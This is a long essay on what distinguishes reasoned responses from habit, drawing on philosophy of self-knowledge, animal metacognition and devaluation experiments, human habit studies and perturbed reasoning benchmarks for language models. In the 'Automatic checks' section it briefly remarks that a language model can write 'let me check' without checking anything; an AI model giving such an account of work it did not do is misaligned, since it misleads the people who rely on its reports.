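Davidson defends the claim about wrong beliefs in *Rational Animals* (1982). He imagines believing that he has a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and being surprised to find no coin. Davidson thinks that this involves more than being startled, because he has to notice that what he believed differs from what he now believes. That is a belief about a belief, so a creature without the concept of belief cannot be surprised in this way. He had already argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that such a creature has no beliefs, since nobody can believe something without understanding that they might be mistaken. He also thought that this understanding requires language.

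Davidson applied this to a dog that Malcolm had described. The dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson agreed that this is a convenient way to explain the barking, but denied that it shows the dog has beliefs. If the cat mews and the dog runs over to the maple, on Davidson's view the dog has changed its behaviour without discovering that it was wrong.

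In a related argument, Sydney Shoemaker's *On Knowing One's Own Mind* (1988) holds that some conflicts between beliefs do not resolve themselves, and a rational person has to investigate which belief to give up. Suppose a woman believes that the staff meeting is on Tuesday and also that it clashes with her Wednesday class, so she looks for the email that announced it. Shoemaker would say that her search makes sense because she knows she holds both beliefs and sees that they can't both be true.

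Tyler Burge, in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), connects reflection with what he calls critical reasoning, in which the reasoner assesses reasons as reasons. If she finds one of her own beliefs unreasonable, she immediately has a reason to change it. If she finds the same fault in a stranger's belief, she has at most a reason to tell him. Burge infers that she must have some way of knowing her own beliefs other than observation and inference, which is how she knows the stranger's. Otherwise, finding a fault in her own belief would not immediately give her a reason to correct it.

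Christine Korsgaard's version concerns reasons in general. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that an animal's perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will. But a person can step back from an impulse to believe something and ask "Shall I believe?" The impulse gives the person a reason only if they can endorse it on reflection.

These arguments share the idea that correcting a mistake seems to mean judging a belief against a standard. It is hard to see how a system could do that without representing the belief as a belief. Something might push the system from one state into another, as the shocks did with the mouse's leg, but the system wouldn't have recognized that anything was wrong.

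### Thinking about the cat

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) argues that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection. In his view, an animal that has beliefs about the world can respond to evidence without having beliefs about those beliefs. On this view, Malcolm's dog would have to register that the mewing comes from the maple and that a cat in the maple isn't in the oak, which are thoughts about cats and trees. It would not also have to think "My belief about the oak was false."

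Davidson could reply that the dog might just as well have concluded that the cat had moved from one tree to the other. Discovering a mistake is different from discovering that things have changed. Likewise, the coin may have fallen out of the pocket, or may never have been there. But these possibilities also imply different things about the coin. A creature that could remember and think about the past could conclude that there had been no coin in the pocket all morning, and stop searching the pavement for it, without having the concept of belief.

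The learning rule for the dog and the metronome is a simpler example of a similar point. The dog learns from the gap between what it expected and what happened, but nothing in the rule classifies the expectation as an expectation or the gap as a mistake. Davidson would be right not to call this surprise in his sense, but the error still leads to its own correction.

Shoemaker's example is also less conclusive than it looks. The woman may look for the email simply because she wants to know when the meeting is, which is a question about the meeting and not about her own beliefs. Reflection helps her more when her own habits of thought cause the error. If she knows that she tends to take 91 for a prime, she will check her answer the next time, and no fact about the number 91 could have given her that warning. Reflection is therefore worth having, because it allows a system to correct some errors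 that it would otherwise keep making, but this doesn't show that correcting an error always requires reflection.

Burge accepts that animals and young children reason, although they do it "blind", without appreciating their reasons as reasons. His argument is about what critical reasoning requires, and he doesn't claim that all reasoning needs reflection.

Susan Hurley argued in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003) that animals can act for reasons that they cannot step back from or apply to other situations. One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee who had learned to use numerals. In an experiment by Sarah Boysen, Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got that dish, and Sheba got the other. She kept pointing to the larger amount, even though pointing to the smaller would have earned her more sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba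 usually pointed to the smaller number. When the real sweets returned, she pointed to the larger amount again.

Hurley thinks that Sheba had a reason for pointing to the smaller numeral, even though she couldn't use the same reason when she saw the sweets. Hurley describes such an animal as having islands of practical rationality. People also fail to do what they know is best for them when there is cake in front of them, and we don't conclude that they never act for reasons. So Sheba's failure with the sweets doesn't show that the reason was never hers. Her pattern of success and failure doesn't settle the harder question of whether she understood the exchange or had only learned which numeral to point to.

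### Why some steps must go unchecked

Under Korsgaard's requirement, an impulse to believe gives a person a reason only after she has endorsed it. A further problem is that she might also question the endorsement, since she finds herself inclined to accept that too. Kornblith raises this objection against anyone who distrusts a belief until reflection has approved it, because reflection is itself a psychological process and can go wrong like any other.

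Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford besides writing the *Alice* books, had shown where this leads in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). His example comes from Euclid, but the arithmetic of 91 works as well:

- A: No number that has 7 and 13 as factors is prime.
- B: 91 has 7 and 13 as factors.
- Z: 91 is not prime.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise promises to accept this too, once Achilles has written it in his notebook as a further premise, C. Achilles writes it down, and the Tortoise accepts A, B and C but still does not accept Z. Achilles has to add a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well. Months later, the notebook contains over a thousand steps and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

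The premises Achilles adds are all true, but they don't get the Tortoise to the conclusion, Z. Accepting that a conclusion follows from some premises is different from drawing it. At some point the Tortoise has to infer Z from what he accepts, and adding another premise to the notebook can't replace that step.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks intelligently about how to do it. Thinking is also an act that people do well or badly, so it would need intelligent thinking before it, and nobody could ever begin. The self-reflection criterion has the same problem. If a step of reasoning counted only after another step of reasoning had checked it, no reasoning would ever get started.

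Ryle thought that skilled action shows know-how that goes beyond applying known facts. Stanley and Krakauer argue instead that skill depends heavily on factual knowledge. Their view leads to its own regress, since someone who knows that she can shoot by fitting an arrow into a bow must also be able to fit the arrow. They end the regress at basic actions such as grasping an object, which adults do not have to learn as skills. So both sides accept that a person does some things without first working out how.

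The argument is consistent with a learner being able to examine any particular step. A bookkeeper can recheck any line of her accounts, but she cannot recheck every line, then every recheck, and so on without end. A defender of the criterion could therefore require only that a learner be *able* to examine each of its beliefs, whether or not it does. This weaker requirement avoids the regress, but it is less useful for telling how a given answer arose, because a person who is able to examine an answer may have given it without doing so.

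### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Some philosophers think that an inference requires a kind of awareness even if nobody checks it. Paul Boghossian, in *What Is Inference?* (2014), imagines a habitually gloomy man. Whenever he thinks that he is having fun, he then thinks that there is a lot of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, and both may be true, but Boghossian says the man has not inferred the second from the first because he does not take the first to support it. On Boghossian's account, a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

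Boghossian's condition helps explain why the woman who snapped "No!" out of annoyance at finding the factors of 91 was not reasoning. The factors caused her answer, but she did not give it because she took them to support it. The condition is also fairly easy to meet in ordinary life. In one of Boghossian's examples, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet. He does this without effort and does not need to stop to reflect.

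However, the condition seems to bring back the Tortoise's regress. If taking A and B to support Z is a further belief, it is Achilles' premise C, and the thinker still has to infer Z from A, B and C. Boghossian answers that taking the premises to support the conclusion is part of following a rule of inference. Someone who follows the rule "from *p* and *if p then q*, conclude *q*" thereby treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, with no extra premise.

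But following a rule seems to involve understanding it, recognising that it applies to the present case and acting accordingly, which looks like another inference. Boghossian recognises this difficulty and concludes that we may have to accept rule-following as something we cannot explain in simpler terms.

He avoids the regress this way, but the solution has a serious drawback. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without following it, and a reasoner is supposed to do more than conform to the rules of logic. If nobody can say what else a reasoner does, the condition doesn't help us decide whether a machine, a chimpanzee or even another person meets it.

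A less mysterious possibility is that taking one thing to support another is largely a matter of accepting the second in a way that depends on accepting the first. Asking whether 91 is composite was one way to test for this dependence. Someone who really infers that 91 is not prime would also withdraw her answer if she found that she had multiplied wrongly. A system could show this pattern without an extra act of endorsement, so the regress would not arise. Boghossian might object that a mere disposition can't explain why the inference is hers, but we could at least look for the disposition.

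### Automatic checks

A system can examine its answers without giving them for reasons. A spelling checker, for example, compares every word against a list, but it does so automatically. A system can also appear to examine its answers when it doesn't. A language model can produce the words "let me check" without checking anything, just as a tired bookkeeper can tick each line of a ledger without taking in the figures.

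Experiments on metacognition in monkeys show how hard it can be to interpret a self-check. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. The best-known experiment, *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001), tested whether monkeys can tell that they have forgotten something. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, could earn a favourite food by picking that picture out from several others. On some trials, it could decline the test before the choices appeared and receive a less attractive food instead. On others, it had to take the test.

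Invented numbers make the logic clear. Suppose there are four pictures to choose from, and the monkey remembers the right one on half the trials. It always succeeds when it remembers and guesses when it does not, so on compulsory tests it scores

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

If it declines tests at random, it will also score about 62.5% on the tests it chooses to take. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will score 100%. A higher score on chosen tests than on compulsory ones is therefore evidence that declining depends on memory, or on something correlated with memory.

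Hampton found this difference. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, his monkeys' memory worsened as the delays grew longer, and they declined more tests after long delays. But when they could decline, they still did well on the long-delay tests they took. Crystal (2019) writes that researchers came to regard this design as the gold standard, partly because Hampton had considered so carefully how simpler mechanisms might produce the same results.

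Those simpler mechanisms are associative. A monkey that earns food for declining a test may learn to decline wherever taking the test tends to earn little food, much as it would learn to avoid a lever that rarely works. It could do this without knowing anything about its own mind. Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to show that rewarding the "uncertain" response directly, as many experiments had done, makes such explanations more plausible. An animal might also come to dislike stimuli on which it has often made mistakes.

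To rule out reward learning as the reason animals avoid difficult trials, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, gave monkeys and people a series of very different tasks. The participants learned how they had done only after a block of trials, and in a changed order, so they could not easily connect a reward with a particular choice. The monkeys still avoided the difficult trials. But Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, argued that simple reinforcement learning can explain such results.

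Le Pelley was writing about perceptual tasks, in which the difficult stimulus is in front of the animal when it decides. In Hampton's memory experiment, the monkey decided whether to take the test before it saw the choices, so it couldn't simply have been avoiding a difficult-looking set. It might have based its decision on the length of the delay, but that would not explain why it did better on the tests it chose to take when the delays were equally long. Or it may sometimes have looked away when the first picture appeared, and later declined the test because it had been distracted. An observer watching its eyes could also have predicted that it would do badly.

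Further experiments make it less likely that the monkeys relied on any single outside cue. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, changed the test in several ways and still found that monkeys declined it when their memory was poor. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that some later tests included trials with no picture to remember, and that monkeys tended to decline these too. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures in a row and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys found this harder when the two pictures had been close together in the sequence, and they avoided more of those tests. The difficulty depended on when the pictures had appeared, so the monkeys could hardly have judged it from how the pictures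 looked.

Hampton (2019) concludes that some metacognition in monkeys seems to rest on introspection of private mental states. He may well be right, but the behavior could still have an associative explanation. A weak memory is a state of the monkey's brain, and a monkey could learn to decline a memory test whenever it is in that state, just as it could learn to decline whenever a red light comes on. The monkey would have introspective access to its memory in the sense used here, because an observer cannot see the memory as they could see the light. But it would still be responding automatically, without weighing any reason to decline.

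## Which tests of behaviour separate reasoning from habit?

A monkey cannot explain why it declined a memory test, so researchers who study animals change something that ought to matter to the animal and watch whether its behaviour changes. The working definition of a reasoned response suggests the same method, since such a response would change if the considerations behind it changed. One of the earliest such experiments, from 1879, became famous in a misleading version.

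### The wasp and the cricket

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside briefly, apparently to check that everything is in order, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. According to the story, an experimenter once did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

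The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, whose results were mixed. One wasp was still going when Fabre gave up after forty rounds, and the others he tried in her colony were just as persistent. In a second colony, wasps of the same species dragged the cricket in after a few rounds. At a third site, the trick worked every time.

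Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells and two co-authors. He left out a different result that appears in the same paragraph as the forty repetitions. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested another species, and their wasp took her grasshopper straight in after they had moved it four times.

Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic version in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to up to fifteen different places. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the routine is fairly rigid, but many wasps can depart from it.

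Either outcome is hard to interpret. According to Keijzer, the zoologist Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. If such a wasp skipped the visit, it would have to find another way to turn. Brockmann thought that going back in was useful because prey easily gets stuck in the tunnel. Repeating the visit may therefore be useful, but that doesn't mean the wasp repeats it for that reason. A wasp that drags the cricket in on the fifth round need not have understood anything either, since animals often stop responding to something just because it keeps happening.

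The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife got a more informative result by changing something the wasp needs to know, the number of caterpillars already in her nest. They studied a related species that looks after several nests at once and visits each one before bringing it more food. They replaced the natural nests with plaster ones so that they could add or remove caterpillars. How much food a wasp brought depended on what she had found on her visit, and the effect lasted into the next day. Yet when they moved a wasp's caterpillar from the entrance, she repeated the routine up to twenty times. The same animal can be rigid in one part of a task and responsive in another, so a single failure doesn't show that all its behaviour is sphexish.

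### Spoiling the food

Psychologists have developed a more controlled test called outcome devaluation. It has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted. One way is to let the rat eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Another is to let it eat as many as it likes.
3. The rat goes back to the lever. No pellets arrive this time, however often it presses, and the experimenter counts the presses.

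The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get pellets, but as much as before if the sight of the lever simply triggers the pressing.

The third step has to take place without food. If pellets still arrived, the rat would taste something disgusting each time it pressed, and that alone could teach it to stop. For example, in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, but less than the others once the pellets returned. To pass the unrewarded test, a rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are bad.

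A rat that has been ill might also lose interest in everything. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this possibility in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind whatever they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group acquired one to the free food. The first group pressed less in the unrewarded test. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so general sickness could not explain the difference.

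The lever itself may have become unpleasant to the rats because it reminded them of the food. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested this in 1985 by teaching rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After the experimenters spoiled one of the foods, the rats mostly stopped making the response that used to produce it. This is difficult to explain unless the rats had learned which response led to which food.

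After many sessions of pressing, however, rats often keep pressing for food that they would refuse to eat, which is a habit by the definition used here. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough.

Habits depend on more than repetition. Bouton's group trained rats to press only while a tone was sounding. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats still pressed less when they no longer wanted the food. In further experiments, pressing became a habit if every tone brought at least one pellet, but not if only half the tones did, even though the researchers had matched the amount of reward. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. He also found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can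 reverse a habit, making the pressing sensitive to the value of the food again.

A rat can also fail the test because it has had too little training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats with 16 training sessions passed, but rats with two or eight did not. Two sessions are hardly enough to form the usual kind of habit. These rats may not yet have learned exactly what pressing produced, in which case spoiling the food would have given them no reason to press less.

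### People who keep adjusting

If practice turns actions into habits in rats, it should do the same in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to show that it does. Participants spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

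de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students cut their presses for that wrist by 74% on average, and for the other by only 2%. Those who had practised 33 times with each signal did not differ reliably from those who had practised twice. In another experiment, participants earned imaginary coins until a "stock market crash" made some of them worthless, and three days of practice again made no difference.

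The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible. In one of them, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses in training and the one-day group averaged 1,897. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, by a similar amount. According to de Wit and colleagues, the only major difference from the original was that Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and the stress may have made them form strong habits faster.

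Two other teams, one using a scanner, also failed to replicate the effect. But in both training groups, most of their participants did not adjust their pressing after eating the snack. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so easily that one day of training is enough. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think these participants still wanted the food. Participants knew nobody would make them eat their winnings on the spot, so some may have been saving food for later. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, or kept pressing because they were bored.

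To check, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome cost participants money instead of earning it. Most of the 107 people in the analysis now adjusted, and the amount of training still had no effect. Those who didn't adjust tended to be people for whom the change of value hadn't worked properly, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found a similar connection when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies.

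This is only a correlation, but it reveals a general weakness of the test. The experimenter has to know that the person pressing for a snack doesn't want it. Someone who presses because she wants popcorn for the bus home has a reason, but the test would count her as acting out of habit.

De Wit and colleagues point out that even real persistence may come from either a strong habit or poor control of an ordinary one. They suggest that poor control may explain why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on these tests.

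Passing the test is also ambiguous, because a person can have a habit and override it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments that force people to respond at a set moment. When people have almost no time to prepare, they tend to make the old, practised response, but with a little longer they make the one they now want. Practice had evidently produced an automatic response that a test without time pressure would have missed.

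Laboratory training may also be too short to form habits. de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took 254. They also describe an experiment in which people who said they habitually ate popcorn at films ate it in a cinema even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the same habit did not predict who would eat stale popcorn. Staleness is a kind of devaluation, and the result suggests that the surroundings triggered the eating.

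Signals can have a similar effect after very little training. In other experiments that de Wit and colleagues review, people could press one key for popcorn and another for chocolates. Seeing a picture they had learned to associate with popcorn made them more likely to press the popcorn key, even after they had eaten their fill of popcorn. Without the picture, they chose what they currently wanted. So whether the same person's press of the same key depends on its outcome can vary with what is on the screen.

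The animal evidence is also somewhat uncertain. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that researchers do not always find the effect of long training in rats. In its experiments with people, practice made responses feel more automatic but did not make participants more likely to keep responding when the outcome lost its value.

### When pressing no longer pays

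Devaluation changes what an animal or person wants, while contingency degradation changes whether the action gets it. In contingency degradation, the food or money is as attractive as before, but it now comes at least as often when the animal or person does nothing.

Researchers measure the connection between an action and an outcome with a simple difference:

ΔP = P(outcome if you act) − P(outcome if you don't)

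Acting makes the outcome more likely if ΔP is positive and less likely if it is negative. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a positive ΔP in training and a negative one in the test. In training, participants saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. A press earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. In the test, a press still earned coins 60% of the time, but a second without a press now earned them 90% of the time, so ΔP was 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Over a two-minute block, pressing every second would earn 72 rewards on average, and never pressing would earn 108.

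In the first experiment, participants practised with one shape for 24 blocks and with another for only six. If practice creates habits, they should have found it harder to stop pressing for the first shape. Before the test, they pressed in about 90% of the available seconds for both shapes. In the test, this fell to 38% for the heavily practised shape and 36% for the other, so there was no real difference between them. Two more experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

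Molinero and colleagues asked participants whether pressing had produced or prevented the coins. On average, participants noticed the change, but individual answers varied widely. Someone who keeps pressing because she believes it still works is mistaken about the task, but her response could still be reasoned.

Devaluation and contingency degradation do not test quite the same thing. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which damage to parts of the hippocampal system made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but left them sensitive to devaluation. Such a rat stops working for food it dislikes but keeps working for food it could get without working. Calling its behaviour either "goal-directed" or "habitual" leaves out one of these results, so it is better to say which change the response is sensitive to.

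### Repeating a choice or planning the next one

In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues described a task they had devised to test for planning in every choice, not just once at the end. A participant first chooses between A and B. Option A leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30%, while B does the reverse. In either state, the participant makes a second choice and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so there is always something to learn.

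Suppose a participant chooses A, which rarely leads to Y, but ends up in Y and wins. A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again. A learner with a model of the task will credit the win to Y and choose B, because B usually leads to Y.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the second learner valued X and Y at 0.5 each before the win, and the win raises Y to 0.8. It works out the value of each first choice from where the choice is likely to lead:

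- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71

So B is now better, although the learner has just won after choosing A. The two learners differ only after an unusual transition:

| What happened after choosing A | Repeater's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state (X), win | A | A |
| Usual state (X), no win | B | B |
| Unusual state (Y), win | A | B |
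| Unusual state (Y), no win | B | A |

Daw and his colleagues found that people behaved partly like repeaters and partly like planners. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would a repeater, but this effect was stronger after a usual transition, as it would be for a planner. Many researchers took this as a sign of two systems in the brain, one for habits and one for planning.

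The evidence supports the planning half of this interpretation better than the habit half. According to de Wit and colleagues, several studies gave people both the two-step task and a devaluation test. People who planned more in the two-step task also adjusted more to devaluation, but how much they repeated rewarded choices was unrelated to how they did on the devaluation test. This isn't very surprising, because a habit persists when the outcome is no longer wanted, whereas the repeater in the table gives up A after a single failure to win.

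Choices that look planned may not be either. In 2015, Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed how simpler learners can imitate a planner in tasks of this kind. For example, a learner could use the last result as a signal for the next choice and acquire four rules:

- After a win in X, choose A.
- After a win in Y, choose B.
- After no win in X, choose B.
- After no win in Y, choose A.

These rules reproduce the planner's column exactly. Yet a learner could pick them up through reward alone, as a rat might learn to press one lever when a light is red and another when it is green. It would not need to represent that A usually leads to X. Akam and his colleagues thought this was a particular risk when subjects get a lot of practice, as laboratory animals usually do.

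An experimenter could tell the two apart by announcing that A and B have swapped destinations. A planner would change its choices at once, while a learner with the four rules would keep applying them until it had lost often enough to learn new ones. This test works only with subjects who understand the announcement, so it cannot be used with rats.

These tests can also mistake planning for habit. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people's choices looked almost entirely planned once the instructions explained the task better and included a story that made sense of the transitions. They also showed that someone who plans carefully but misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of planner and repeater. The apparent habit in some earlier results may therefore have been confusion about the task.

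### An air puff that nobody expects

Even conditioning may involve reasoning in people, though Pavlov explained it without referring to reasoning. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the tone. In *The Propositional Nature of Human Associative Learning* (2009), Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argue that people work out that the tone signals the puff, and that this belief produces the blink. They reject the traditional explanation that the pairings automatically strengthen a link between the tone and the puff.

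Much of the evidence fits their view. People who have not noticed which signal goes with which outcome usually show little or no conditioning. When an experimenter tells people who have learned to fear a light that no more shocks will follow it, their fear response often drops before they have seen the light without a shock. This should not happen if only experience can strengthen or weaken the link between the light and the shock.

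Mitchell and his colleagues also appeal to an effect called blocking. Suppose a patient has an allergic reaction after eating shrimp. Later he eats shrimp and peanuts together and has the same reaction. People who learn about this case tend to think the peanuts are harmless. They might reason that if peanuts also caused a reaction, the second one would have been worse. This inference makes sense only if the effects of two foods add up, and people show more blocking when they have first seen evidence that such effects add up. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also predicts blocking, but it does not explain why that evidence should matter.

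In 1985, the French psychologist Pierre Perruchet found a result that is harder for them to explain. He played people a tone and, on a random half of the trials, followed it with a puff of air. By chance, some runs of trials all had puffs and others had none. Before each tone, people rated how strongly they expected a puff. After a run of puffs they expected one *less*, apparently because they felt that the luck had to change. This is the gambler's fallacy, since earlier trials had no effect on the next one. But after the same runs, they were *more* likely to blink at the tone.

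If expectation caused the blink, people should have blinked less often as their expectation fell. Instead, they blinked more often after a run of pairings, as an automatic learning rule would predict. Mitchell and his colleagues accept that this is a serious challenge. One reply is that a series of puffs may make the eye more irritable, so people blink more at anything without having learned more about the tone. Experimenters can test this by presenting the same puffs separately from the tones, and the dispute now depends largely on such controls.

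Even if the traditional explanation is right about the blink, it may be wrong about people's judgements of shrimp and peanuts, because blinking is much closer to a reflex. Perruchet's design is valuable either way, because in it what a person believes moves in the opposite direction from what an automatic process would do. In most experiments the two rise and fall together, so neither can be singled out as the cause. In Perruchet's, if the response goes against the belief, that belief did not produce it.

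### Familiar problems with something changed

Experimenters can change what makes a language model's answer correct, much as they can make food less valuable to an animal by feeding it until it is full. Some tests change only the surface details of a familiar problem, such as the names or numbers. Others keep the wording almost the same but change the rules, so that the familiar answer or method becomes wrong.

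In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base nine, which has no digit 9, so 8 is followed by 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 46 + 25 = 71, but in base nine the sum is 72, because 6 and 5 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over. A system that has only learned what usually follows "46 + 25 =" will tend to produce 71. OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other models tested did better than chance on many of the altered tasks but considerably worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule, because a model that misunderstood it would fail however well it could add.

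Another experiment from the same year kept the rule the same and varied how likely the answer was. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Shifting each letter back should work about equally well on both, so GPT-4 was evidently relying partly on what sentences usually look like. This doesn't mean that it ignored the cipher.

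*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on altered versions of a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Changing the names and numbers had little effect on the best models of the time, but adding an irrelevant remark could have a large effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

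This error resembles a habit, because the numbers in school problems are nearly always needed for the answer. It could also be a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant, since people usually have a reason for mentioning the size of kiwis. Pupils make similar mistakes, so a fair comparison would give people the same altered problems.

For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made two sets of altered problems from 279 difficult competition problems. The original method of solution still worked in the first set, but a small change of wording made it useless in the second. Two models trained to write out long chains of steps before answering did worse on the second set than on the original problems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower.

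Suppose a problem is changed so that the solver must find the *first* digit of 7¹⁰⁰ instead of the *last*. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, so the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ is 1. The first digit is 3, but the repeating pattern doesn't help to find it, and a solver needs logarithms or a very long multiplication. A model that uses the pattern anyway and answers 1 has correctly carried out a familiar method where it doesn't apply, rather than recalled a stored answer. Huang and colleagues found errors of this sort among the models' solutions.

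Scores may have dropped partly because the altered problems were harder. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones tested in all these studies, and the old scores cannot be assumed to apply to them. Testers cannot just reuse the old alterations, because developers may train the next models on text that includes the published problems.

A model's failure on a test needs careful interpretation, as a person's does in experiments where people press keys for snacks. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, and beyond a certain size the models' accuracy fell to zero. Critics replied that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Failure on those puzzles shows nothing about how a model reasons. The critics also objected to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between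 pegs. With 15 discs it takes at least 32,767 moves, and a model may be unable to write them all within its length limit even if it knows how to find each one.

A model that correctly answers the same sum with 71 in base ten and 72 in base nine has shown that its answer depends on the base as well as on the digits. The tester can then try base eleven or an invented order of digits, and each success makes it less likely that the model is repeating stored sums. But a well-drilled routine for adding in any base would pass all these tests. Most adults carry the ten without thinking about why, and someone with enough practice could carry the nine just as automatically.

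## Can people tell which of their own responses were reasoned?

Psychologists spoil a rat's food to find out why it presses a lever. They can ask a person why she pressed a key, but her answer is useful only if she knows. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, people who explain a choice are mostly guessing at a plausible cause.

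### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence came from an experiment on whether the scent of clothes affects how people rate them. Scent had no effect, but Nisbett and Wilson noticed that the position of the clothes did. In one version, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by, supposedly for a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

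The interviewers then asked people why they had chosen that pair, and nobody mentioned its position. According to Newell and Shanks's (2014) critical review of such experiments, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, people instead cited features of the stockings, such as their quality. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no. Many gave the interviewer a worried look, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a madman.

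In another of the experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that their mothers used Tide or they liked the box.

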